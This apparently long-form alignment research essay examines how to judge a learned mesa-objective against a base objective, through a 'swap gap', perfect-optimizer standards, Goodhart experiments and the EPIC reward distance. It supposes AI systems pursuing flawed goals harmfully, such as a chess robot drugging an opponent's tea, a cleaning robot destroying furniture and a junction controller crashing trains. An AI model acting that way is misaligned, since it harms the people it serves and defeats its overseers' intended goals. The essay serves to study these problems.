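People don't generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, company and freedom from pain. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why natural selection, which favors whatever leads to descendants, produced these other wants. They argue that wanting only descendants is best for a creature that fully understands how the world works, but generally not for any other.

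In the model, a creature decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The creature forms an estimate, δ, of how much eating would raise its chance of success. It values success at 1 and may also value eating for its own sake, by an amount y. It eats if δ + y is greater than zero. A creature that cares only about success has y = 0.

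Let Δ be the true effect of eating on the chance of success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The creature is undecided when δ = −y. The equation requires that eating neither help nor harm it, on average, in these cases. If its estimates are right when it is undecided, y should be zero. If it tends to undervalue food when undecided, a taste for eating corrects the error. The right value of y depends on the error in these cases, so a creature that overestimates the value of food on average across all cases may still need a taste for eating.

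One of their examples shows how the swap gap behaves. Refusing the food always gives a one-in-three chance of success. The chance of success after eating varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the creature observes it accurately. But the creature's impression of its chances if it refuses is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best value of y turns out to be 1/3. From these assumptions we can work out how often each creature succeeds:

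| Creature | Cares only about success | Also values eating at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy impression of refusing | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Knows both chances exactly | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The two goals are the same in both rows, but the taste for eating has a swap gap of about −2.5 percentage points for the ill-informed creature and about +5.6 points for the well-informed one, which now eats every time.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can change the creature's goal much more easily than it can improve its beliefs. A mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on reproduction would take vastly more trial and error. Their model represents this limit by forcing the creature to interpret all its signals with the same rule, and they acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption.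 A creature that interpreted every signal correctly would need no taste for food, but they show that even the best single rule will usually leave some use for such tastes.

The same reasoning can lead to much stranger goals when a creature's judgment is more reliable in some situations than in others. Suppose it judges the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but is bad at judging whether it can safely skip a meal, since a famine may come without warning. A fixed desire for meat strong enough to prevent skipped meals would also send it on reckless hunts. It does better if seeing uneaten meat makes it unhappy, because this strengthens the temptation to eat meat in front of it without affecting its decision to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson,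 2011) makes a related argument about why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy the results of their choices. These models show what selection could favor, but they are not evidence that human tastes arose this way.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning. By selecting a mesa-objective that contains useful proxies, training does some of the mesa-optimizer's computation in advance, which leaves the mesa-optimizer more computation for planning. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards proxies to increase with the complexity of the environment, since there is more computation to save. They also warn that penalizing slow computation, which might discourage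 mesa-optimizers from forming at all, could make the ones that do form more likely to pursue proxies. A negative swap gap can therefore help explain why training selects M.

### Other agents' reactions

In all the cases so far, the wrong goal would lose its advantage if the optimizer were better. Economists have studied an exception, called *strategic delegation*, in which the advantage comes from how a competitor responds. A company's owners want profit, but they may earn more by hiring a manager who wants something else.

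Suppose two firms sell the same product and it costs nothing to make. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. Both managers choose their output at the same time, each knowing what the other is trying to maximize. If firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁. For a given q₂, the output that maximizes this is

q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2

and the rule for firm 2 is the same with the numbers exchanged. Only one pair of outputs satisfies both rules, which is 4 each. The price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

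Now firm 1's owner offers the manager a new contract, which the rival can see. The manager will act to maximize profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The bonus makes each unit more attractive, so the manager's rule becomes

q₁ = (15 − q₂)/2

Firm 2 still maximizes profit. The rules now meet at q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 3. The price falls to 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. If B is the owner's profit and M is profit plus the bonus, the swap gap is 16 − 18 = −2. (The 18 is profit before the manager's pay, which the owner can set at the same overall level under either contract.)

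Each manager chooses the best possible output for their own goal, given what the other does, and neither has a false belief or fails to think far enough ahead. The bonus changes the outcome because firm 2 expects a manager with a sales bonus to produce a lot, and its best response is to produce less. A manager who only wanted profit couldn't get the same result by promising to produce 6. If firm 2 believed the promise and produced 3, the profit-seeking manager would do better to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. Firm 2 can work this out, so it would believe the promise only if the manager had the bonus.

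The advantage therefore depends on firm 2 knowing about the bonus. If it doesn't know, it goes on producing 4. Firm 1's manager then produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and firm 1 earns only 13.75. The gap is now 16 − 13.75 = 2.25, so the same bonus now gives the manager a goal that is bad for the owner.

In a 1985 model by the economist John Vickers, managers care about output as well as profit, as in the example above. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied contracts that reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Such a contract makes the manager give less weight to costs. It would have no effect in the example above, which has no costs, so the bonus there is per unit instead. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, on the grounds that contracts tend to last and managers would learn each other's real incentives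 through repeated dealings.

If both owners in the example do this, each would settle on a bonus of 2.4 per unit. Both firms then produce 4.8, the price falls to 2.4, and each earns 11.52, down from the original 16. Fershtman and Judd prove the general result for two firms with equal costs that compete by choosing quantities. Each owner gains by distorting the manager's goal, whether or not the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

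Which distortion helps the owner also depends on the kind of competition. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants the rival to keep its price high. A manager who visibly cares less about sales will charge more, and the rival then raises its price too. Here both firms profit when both owners distort their managers' goals. Sklivas (1987) reached similar conclusions about the two kinds of competition. The effect disappears without a competitor to influence, and Fershtman and Judd show that in their quantity model it also fades as the number of firms grows.

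Better optimization alone therefore doesn't guarantee that B beats M. An AI system could be in the manager's position if other agents can see its goal, or infer it from experience, and change their behavior in response. The score V_B(P, M) then includes the effects of being known to have goal M and of the choices the system makes in pursuing M.

### A good goal for the agent, or a bad goal with compensation?

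If the swap gap is negative, we can call M a good goal for this agent in these circumstances, even though it differs from B. We can also call it a bad goal whose effects happen to be cancelled by something else, such as a false belief, a short planning horizon or a cautious competitor. We can't use the scores to choose between these descriptions, because both predict the same result from the same run.

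The thirst penalty seems like a good goal for the simulated animal, because thirst prevents it from eating and the designer chose the penalty for an animal that learns slowly. Nobody would call the robot's goal of reducing the amount of stuff in existence a good one, even while the robot believed that cleaning destroyed dirt. Yet both goals scored well for the same general reason: they suited the optimizers that pursued them.

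Perhaps the two cases differ in what we expect to happen if the optimizer improves. An animal that understood water perfectly would lose little by still disliking thirst, whereas an improved robot would stop cleaning entirely and might start destroying the furniture. If so, the unfavorable description is partly a prediction about other optimizers, and how much it should count in a safety judgment depends on whether P is likely to change.

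The manager fits this account less well. The owner chose the bonus to get the rival's reaction and, knowing everything relevant, would choose it again, so it is odd to say that the reaction compensates for a bad goal. But the goal is good only while the contract is visible, and making the manager more skilled wouldn't reveal a hidden fault in it. To call M bad regardless of which agent pursues it, we need a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's limits, and the natural candidate is what a perfect optimizer would do with M.

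## Does assuming a perfect optimizer isolate the goal?

In November 2020, Hubinger published *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* to settle what various alignment terms meant. He defined them so that solving the narrower problems would solve the broader ones, and in several of the definitions he judged a goal by what a perfect optimizer would do with it.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no action that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. |
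| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with B. |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective, even in situations unlike its training. |
| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's M is impact aligned with B. |

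Inner alignment is supposed to guarantee objective robustness, because a mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective should match its mesa-objective. If the behavioural objective is also a goal that people would be happy with, the agent is intent aligned. An agent that is both intent aligned and capability robust is impact aligned. These implications don't hold in reverse. For example, a model that does no internal search has no mesa-objective, so it can't be inner aligned, but it can still behave well.

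The condition for inner alignment refers to "the optimal policy for its mesa-objective", the policy that scores highest on M, whether or not the actual system could find it. We then judge that policy by B. The system's own search procedure, beliefs and computing budget don't affect the result. In a footnote, Hubinger explains that he means the behavior we would see if the agent never made mistakes. The two maze models from earlier, a skilled navigator and a random wanderer, both had the goal of reaching red things. This definition classifies them the same way, because the best policy for reaching red things is the same for both.

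In terms of the swap gap, we are choosing a perfect optimizer, P*, as the one that runs both goals. P* reaches the best available score when it pursues B, so

D(P*) = V_B* − V_B(P*, M)

This is also the regret of (P*, M). It can't be negative unless other agents react to the goal, as they do in strategic delegation. So a false belief can no longer make the opposite of B look better than B. In the three-action example, D(P*) is 10, and the robot that wants less stuff in existence no longer gets credit for cleaning.

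But the actual agent may be better off with a goal that fails this test. A taste for eating helped Samuelson and Swinkels's ill-informed creature but left the well-informed one 5.6 percentage points worse off. If we assume a perfect optimizer, we see only the loss. It is unclear whether a loss of that size would count as a failure of inner alignment, because Hubinger's condition is that the policy not be bad by the standard of B, and B is a score with no set threshold for "bad".

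The definitions also still have to account for the actual optimizer, but they do so under capability robustness. One commenter gave the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI and causes a catastrophe. Because her aims are good, Hubinger's implications require that she lack capability robustness. But she may be excellent at her job, and the commenter couldn't see in what sense she lacked it. The definitions don't specify how well an agent must perform to be capability robust, or in which unfamiliar situations.

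### How well must the agent do?

Hubinger's first version of intent alignment required only that the agent's behavioural objective be "aligned with humans", and didn't mention optimal policies. A commenter asked what it means for an objective, as opposed to an agent, to be aligned. It could mean that an agent doing well on the objective wouldn't do anything terrible. Whether the objective is aligned would then depend on how well the agent does. A weak robot that wants to beat you at chess just looks for good moves, but a stronger one with the same goal might drug your tea, so the objective would be aligned for the first robot and misaligned for the second. Or it could mean that no agent would do anything terrible in pursuit of the objective, however powerful it was and whatever opportunities it had. The commenter thought that people often meant this, and pointed out that it differs from requiring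 the agent to behave well given its actual abilities.

Hubinger replied that he should probably use his definition of outer alignment, which already referred to models that perform optimally. The commenter noticed that the two definitions now referred to each other, so Hubinger changed the definition of intent alignment to refer directly to optimal policies. He thus added the perfect optimizer to this definition to specify how well a model performs.

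*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, a later essay, disputes this sort of standard. Its author used to picture success as AI systems whose values we would be happy to see optimized more or less arbitrarily hard, but now considers that the wrong standard to focus on. I think the objection is right if we are asking whether a particular system is safe to use, because the chess robot might never become strong enough to think of the tea. The objection is weaker if we only want to know whether the robot's goal has a flaw that its weakness hides.

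### Unlimited computing power

The computer engineer Wei Dai had earlier proposed a similar standard in a discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Dai gave the example of an AI that mostly infers its user's wants correctly but doesn't realize that the user objects to running simulations of minds that suffer. Some misunderstandings are surely so severe that the AI no longer counts as trying to do what the user wants, but Dai didn't know which. He suggested a more formal definition, under which an AI is "X% Aligned" if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible.

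Christiano's first objection was that this evaluates how well a design solves an unrealistic problem. Many things besides alignment affect how much value an AI achieves. For instance, it might blow up the world in a physics experiment. Unlimited computing power would help prevent that, since the AI could work through every possible theory of physics before doing anything risky. But if its competitors didn't have the same power, it would also face no pressure to cut corners, and most of the difficulties that Christiano does regard as alignment problems would disappear too. A design that learned detailed emulations of human brains and ran them very fast would probably do well, though it has little in common with the approaches Christiano considers promising.

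Dai replied that fast brain emulations also seemed to satisfy Christiano's own definition. He saw no harm in leaving competition and computing limits out of the definition of alignment, since people could add terms such as "feasibly aligned" for realistic cases.

This led Christiano to a second objection, which I think is more serious. Dai's definition only covers an AI with unlimited computing power, so it leaves open how the AI behaves when people use it. An AI with a poor model of its operator might do damage, yet score perfectly on Dai's measure because infinite computation would have fixed the model. Christiano allowed that the idealized case could be a useful step towards a realistic definition. He suggested calling it "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned" for systems that are aligned as people build and run them.

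He didn't think even the idealized version was easy to define. His own attempt gave the system infinite computing power and perfect information about the operator, and it left a placeholder for what the operator's preferences really are. In the three-action example, the optimizer that confuses actions 1 and 3 already makes the best choice given its beliefs, so more computing power wouldn't correct its answer. It needs information about what the actions do. Assuming unlimited computation is therefore different from assuming an optimal policy.

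### When several policies are optimal

Hubinger's definition refers to *the* optimal policy, but a goal can have more than one. Suppose we change M in the three-action example so that y and z both score 10. A perfect optimizer no longer prefers action 3 to action 2. If it takes action 2, it scores 6 on B and the swap gap is 4. If it takes action 3, it scores 0 and the gap is 10. Some feature of the optimizer, perhaps the order in which it checks its options, has to break the tie. If a goal gives every outcome the same score, every policy is optimal, including the best and the worst as measured by B.

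We could break ties as Neth suggests in *Against Proxy Optimization*, by using the tied option with the lowest true value. The gap is then 10. The definition that Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* depends on the best tied option instead. They call a goal *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimizer and every set of starting probabilities, the expected value to humans ends up at or below some level η as optimizing power grows without limit. This requires every tied option to be worth η or less, because some optimizer could go straight to the best of them. With the changed M, one optimizer might end at y, which is worth 6, so the goal isn't 5-catastrophic even though another optimizer would end at 0.

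For a safety check, the worst case is the better rule, since we seldom know how a system breaks ties. Cross and colleagues instead want to identify goals certain to do harm under strong optimization, so a goal that does harm only under some optimizers doesn't qualify.

### What does a perfect optimizer know?

An optimal policy is optimal for some environment and some body of information. When a reader asked Hubinger whether he meant the training or deployment environment, he chose deployment. He added that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, in which case we couldn't use it to score the optimal policy.

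Even if an agent optimizes perfectly given what it knows, the verdict can depend on what it knows. Suppose the agent can take outcome y or open a sealed box, which is equally likely to contain x or z. Outcomes x, y and z score 10, 6 and 0 under B, as before, and 0, 6 and 10 under M. With either goal, an agent that can't see into the box expects 5 from opening it, so it takes y, and the swap gap is 0. Now suppose the agent knows what is inside. With B, it opens the box if it contains x and otherwise takes y, for an average B-score of 8. With M, it opens the box if it contains z and otherwise takes y, for an average B-score of 3. The swap gap is then 5.

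A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post by Abram Demski, argued that this problem is more fundamental. An agent that maximizes expected utility applies its utility function to things in its own model of the world, not directly to the world. Without a model, the function doesn't refer to anything. Similarly, you can ruin an image classifier by changing the objective so that it rewards "true" where it used to reward "false", or get the same result by leaving the objective alone and swapping the labels in the training data. The commenter concluded that the objective, the data and the prior (the beliefs that an optimizer starts with) have to be treated as a unit.

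The three-action example shows the same equivalence. An agent that pursues B but confuses actions 1 and 3 expects scores of 0, 6 and 10. An agent that pursues M with accurate beliefs expects 0, 5 and 10. Both rank the actions in the same order, so the first agent's mistaken beliefs have the same effect on its ranking as a faulty goal would.

Demski agreed that an objective and a prior can cause the same trouble, but not that this makes them inseparable. He proposed calling the utility function the "pointer" and grouping the prior with the search procedure, since those two tend to blend together in machine learning. He admitted that this division was imperfect but thought it good enough for discussing inner alignment. It is nearly the same as the division between M and P. To judge M alone by assuming a perfect optimizer, we would still have to supply a prior, and the obvious choice is one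 that matches the truth. That choice is reasonable, but it means judging M as the goal of an agent that knows far more than the real one.

### Small errors under strong optimization

Another difficulty is that perfect optimization can turn a small flaw in a goal into a very large loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. People give a robot a goal that includes only some of these attributes.

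The first theorem says that if the robot's optimization settles on some state of the world, every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute a little further and use the resources to increase one that its goal includes. The second theorem assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. It concludes that human utility eventually falls below any given level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any algorithm that drives the robot's goal to its maximum.

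Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them by

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

In the best possible state, happiness (x) and beauty (y) are each about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A perfect optimizer that maximizes only happiness raises it to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0, so the total is 4.25 and the swap gap is about 2.4. If beauty can fall as low as −10, the optimizer takes it all the way down. This raises happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the total drops to −5.68 and the gap grows to about 12.3. The gap is now about five times as large because beauty can fall further, although neither goal has changed.

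Neth objects that the second theorem shows only that pursuing an incomplete goal would make things worse if the missing attributes could fall far enough, not that it does make things worse. In his example, an optimizer that starts with 2 of each attribute improves the total from 4 to 4.25. He also objects that the theorem's assumption excludes any utility function with a floor, though incomplete goals can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a replacement assumption, *Actual Balance*: some attribute missing from the goal is above its minimum today, and any state in which it was at its minimum would be worse than today's. If so, fully optimizing the incomplete goal leaves us worse off than doing nothing. This assumption is more plausible, but the conclusion still concerns only the long run. Neth acknowledges that we can't say how soon the damage arrives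 without knowing more about the optimizer.

Leaving out beauty is arguably not a small error. Cross and colleagues allow much smaller ones. In their example, an AI controls a railway junction with two switches, which together have four possible states. One state makes two trains crash. The AI's goal gives the other three states exactly the values humans give them, but ranks the crash highest.

| State | Value to humans | Value under the AI's goal |
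|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, a goal that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, however many states there are. When the world varies continuously, any limits on how often and how much the AI's goal disagrees with the human one, short of requiring perfect agreement, still allow some catastrophic goal. To construct one, they add a very thin spike of value at the state that humans like least. A goal can also do badly if it includes every attribute that people care about but weighs them wrongly. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices all the satisfaction to serve as many meals as it can.

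The railway example also lets us see what happens before the limit. One of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe, the *Boltzmann optimizer*, starts with some probability p(s) for each state s and shifts it towards states that score well on its goal G. The new probability of s is proportional to

p(s) · e^(k·G(s))

where k measures optimizing power. At k = 0 nothing changes, and as k grows the probability concentrates on the best state. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 0.001 and the other states are equally likely. The expected values to humans are then as follows.

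| Power k | Pursuing human values | Pursuing the AI's goal | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

At k = 10, optimizing for the AI's goal improves the outcome almost as much as optimizing for the right goal would. Someone who tested the system at that level would find almost nothing wrong. Assuming a perfect optimizer reveals the flaw, which is an advantage of the standard.

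But assuming a perfect optimizer can hide large differences between goals. Another goal could reverse human values completely, scoring each state as 1 minus its human value. A perfect optimizer with this goal also causes the crash, so D(P*) is 0.9 for both goals, even though the first is wrong about only one state and the second is wrong about everything. At k = 10 they are easy to tell apart, because the reversed goal already has a gap of 0.51. If nearly every imperfect goal leads to disaster under perfect optimization, judging goals that way doesn't help us choose among them.

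Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic goals exist. They consider the spiked goal unnatural and make no claim about how likely training is to produce one. Experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) give some idea of frequency. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

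Karwowski and colleagues used small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and worlds with random connections between states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behavior to a nearly optimal policy. They applied this pressure in two ways to check that the method didn't matter much. One gradually removed a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the other made the agent choose the best-looking action more and more consistently.

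In 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. That is often enough to worry about, but in about four in five experiments the final push towards a perfect optimizer did not cause such a fall. The 19.3% includes any fall, however slight, and depends on how the experimenters sampled the reward functions, so it is not an estimate of how likely a mesa-objective is to behave this way.

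Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with earlier steps given more weight. This makes each policy a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy scores better the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, an optimizer that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction will at first improve the true reward too. Eventually it hits a face and has to move along it, in a new direction that still increases the proxy reward but may decrease the true reward. Each further face changes its direction again, which can also lead to a conflict. The same two rewards can therefore agree for part of the optimization and conflict for the rest, and where the conflict starts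 depends on the limits of what is possible in that environment.

Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to work out when to stop optimizing. If you know an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, you can stop as soon as the proxy is improving too slowly, relative to the distance moved, to guarantee that the true reward isn't falling. In their tests, this prevented every fall. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within the bound. An imperfect optimizer is therefore sometimes better for B, but deliberately limiting an optimizer can also give up reward it could have safely gained.

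As another remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the robot's goal at regular intervals as the world changes. They prove that people can keep gaining from a series of incomplete goals under further assumptions, including that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the things they left out of the goals because they couldn't measure them. But the result does show that the perfect-optimizer test assumes one fixed goal, pursued to its limit with nobody stepping in. A goal that fails this test could still be useful under supervision.

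### Judging a goal by a class of optimizers

If a single perfect optimizer is too special a case, we might look at the results of pairing a goal with many different optimizers. Cross and colleagues' definition already covers every optimizer, but it counts only agents with a certain competence as optimizers. As an optimizer gains power, its average score on its own goal must never fall, and in the limit it must be as high as possible. The agent that confuses actions 1 and 3 doesn't qualify, since it gets the lowest possible score on whichever goal it pursues.

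Let us admit the confused agent and see what happens. Suppose an optimizer has correct beliefs about the three actions with probability p and otherwise has the effects of actions 1 and 3 reversed. It is fully confident either way. We already know that the swap gap for the original M is 10 with correct beliefs and −10 with reversed ones, so on average

D = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

At p = 0.5 the gap is 0.

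For comparison, take a second goal, N, that scores y at 10 and the other outcomes at 0. An agent with this goal takes action 2, which it understands correctly whatever it believes about the other two actions, so it always scores 6 on B. An agent with goal B averages 10p, so the gap for N is 10p − 6.

| Way of judging | Gap for M (the opposite of B) | Gap for N (prefers y) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimizer, p = 1 | 10 | 4 |
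| Every optimizer with p of at least 0.8 | 6 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Average over p from 0.8 to 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Average over p from 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole curve | 20p − 10 | 10p − 6 |

If we average uniformly over p from 0 to 1, the gap for M, the exact opposite of B, is zero. The gap for B itself is also zero, because the average gives an agent that is always wrong about the actions the same weight as one that is always right, and the two cancel. If we instead give better-informed agents more weight, for example in proportion to p, the average gap for M becomes about 3.3. M and B are the same in both calculations, so the result depends partly on which optimizers we include and how we weight them.

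Excluding incompetent optimizers is not a complete fix, because no competence threshold short of perfection rules out a negative gap for every goal and every set of outcomes. One option is to require that an optimizer do better than chance at its own goal. An agent pursuing M averages 10p on M, and random choice averages 5, so the threshold would be p = 0.5. Above that, the gap is always positive for M, as we would want, but it can be negative for N. An agent with p = 0.55 does better than chance with either B or M, yet it scores 6 on B if it pursues N and only 5.5 if it pursues B. We could raise the threshold to 0.6, but if outcome y had a B-score of 9, pursuing N would score higher on B than pursuing B for every p below 0.9.

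The negative gaps come from overconfidence. An agent that is right 55% of the time and knows it would see that action 1 is worth 5.5 on average and action 2 is worth 6. With B as its goal, it would take action 2, and N would lose its advantage. More generally, suppose an agent assigns correct probabilities given its information, considers every available option and picks the best for its goal. If its goal is B, it picks the option with the highest expected B-score. Changing the goal doesn't change the options, so no other goal can lead to a higher B-score on average, again leaving aside how other agents react. The swap gap is therefore never negative for such an agent, even if it knows very little.

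That makes the class attractive and less extreme than perfect optimizers with full knowledge, but the size of the gap still depends on how much the agents know. If each agent in the three-action example knows its own p, the uniform average for M rises from 0 to about 5.1, because agents with p below 0.5 now know to act on the opposite of their first impression and do well too. An actual mesa-optimizer also need not belong to the class. Sorg and colleagues' bird didn't, because it had a mistaken model of where worms appear.

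We could report the whole curve instead of choosing one value of p. This loses no information, and it separates M from B, whose gap is zero at every p. But it doesn't always show which of two goals is worse. The lines for M and N cross at p = 0.4, and M has the larger gap only above that point. To rank them, we have to decide which values of p matter. If the purpose is safety, these are presumably the values the system has now or might reach later, so the ranking depends partly on a forecast about P. If we learned that the system was going to get better information, we would have to revise our judgment of M even though M had not changed.

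## Can two goals be compared without running any optimizer?

Ranking M against N required a choice of optimizers, and the sensible choice depended on a forecast about P. We could avoid this by comparing each goal with B directly, without running an optimizer, provided the goals score the same things. A critic of Hubinger and colleagues has argued that B and M score different things.

### Do B and M score the same things?

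Training a program to play Go involves comparing whole programs, so B gives each program a score, such as how often it wins. If the program is a mesa-optimizer, M scores whatever the program searches through on its turn, perhaps sequences of moves. Hubinger and colleagues define robust alignment as agreement between the two objectives, but the critic saw no general way to say what it means for a function of programs to agree with a function of moves. On this view, it is misleading to speak of a gap between B and M that better training could narrow. Robust alignment would be an odd extreme case at best, and perhaps impossible.

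One reply gives the example of two robots, one with the goal of turning the world into paperclips and the other with the goal of turning it into staples. Each robot searches only through its own actions, but we can tell that their goals conflict because we can write both as scores for states of the same world.

Another reply spells out a translation. Training often scores a program by running it on many tasks and averaging the scores of its outputs:

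B(program) = E[u(x, the program's output on x)]

Here x is a task and u is the function that scores a single output, so u can stand in for B. To translate M into a score for outputs, we need to know which output the program would produce if its search selected a given item. Each output then gets the M-score of the item that leads to it, or a very low score if no item does. Both goals now score outputs, so we can measure a distance between them.

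The translation assumes that B is an average over outputs. This assumption fails if training also penalizes slow programs, because B then depends on how a program works as well as on what it produces. We also need a rule for when several items lead to the same output but have different M-scores.

A more serious problem is that M scores *predicted* results, so if we translate it into scores for actions, those scores also depend on the optimizer's beliefs. In the three-action example, actions 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 0, 5 and 10 if the agent's beliefs are accurate. If the agent confuses actions 1 and 3, they get 10, 5 and 0, which is the same order as under B. To keep beliefs out, we have to translate M into scores for what actually happens in the world, which requires knowing which real events the items in the program's internal model stand for.

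Someone also suggested ignoring how the program searches and comparing typical high-scoring items under each goal. But we would need a way to pick those items, and picking at random from the top tenth, for example, is itself a simple optimizer.

### Differences that don't matter

Suppose we have a good translation, so B and M are both reward functions over the same events. Each gives a reward R(s, a, s′) when an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under R, with rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

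We can't measure how much two goals differ by subtracting one's rewards from the other's. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policies are best. If a goal's rewards are all tiny, flipping their signs barely changes the numbers, yet it reverses how the goal ranks policies.

A less obvious harmless change is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent's starting room has potential 0 and the hallway has potential 0.5. Stepping into the hallway adds 0.45 to the reward. Stepping back subtracts 0.5, or 0.45 after one step of discounting, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does, so every policy's total changes by the same amount.

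Gleave and colleagues call B and M equivalent if

M(s, a, s′) = λB(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. This builds on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who also showed that shaping is the only addition that is always safe. For any other kind of addition, there is some reward and some environment in which the old and new optimal policies have nothing in common.

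Equivalent goals can still have a nonzero swap gap when the optimizer is imperfect, as the halved copy of B did. Engineers often add shaping because it helps real agents learn faster.

### EPIC

The first distance to ignore these differences was EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues calculate in two steps. The first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

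R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters A, S and S′ stand for actions and states drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s′, it increases the reward for entering s′ but lowers the average reward for leaving s′, which is the first term in the brackets. After discounting, the two changes cancel. The second term does the same for s, and the third removes any constant.

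The next step measures the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards across possible moves, each with a chosen weight. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is

d(B, M) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for rewards with no correlation.

In the three-action example, the agent acts only once, so shaping can only add the same constant to every outcome, which doesn't change the correlation either. With equal weights, B's scores of 10, 6 and 0 average 5.33, and M's scores of 0, 5 and 10 average 5.

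| Outcome | B minus its average | M minus its average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4.67 | −5 | −23.33 |
| y | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| z | −5.33 | 5 | −26.67 |

The products sum to −50. The squares in the B column sum to 50.67 and those in the M column to 50, so

ρ = −50/√(50.67 × 50) ≈ −0.993

d = √((1 + 0.993)/2) ≈ 0.998

Measured by EPIC, M is almost as far from B as any goal can be, and this distance doesn't depend on whether anyone's beliefs are right. EPIC also correctly gives a distance of 0 between B and its halved copy.

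The choice of weights can still make a goal N look nearly harmless or nearly the opposite of B. N gives 10 to y and 0 to the other outcomes. Both goals rank y above z, but only N ranks y above x. With equal weights, N's distance from B is 0.67. If x has a weight of 0.01 and the others share the rest equally, the distance falls to 0.16. If z has the small weight instead, the distance rises to 0.97.

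Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much a perfect optimizer can lose. Let π_B and π_M be optimal policies for the two goals in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Suppose that, at every step, each policy makes each possible move with a probability at most K times its weight in the distance calculation. Then

J_B(π_B) − J_B(π_M) ≤ 16K‖B‖₂ d(B, M)/(1 − γ)

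where ‖B‖₂ measures the overall size of B's rewards. The left side is the perfect optimizer's swap gap. K is the penalty for badly chosen weights: a perfect optimizer for B always goes to x, so when x has a weight of only 0.01, K must be at least 100.

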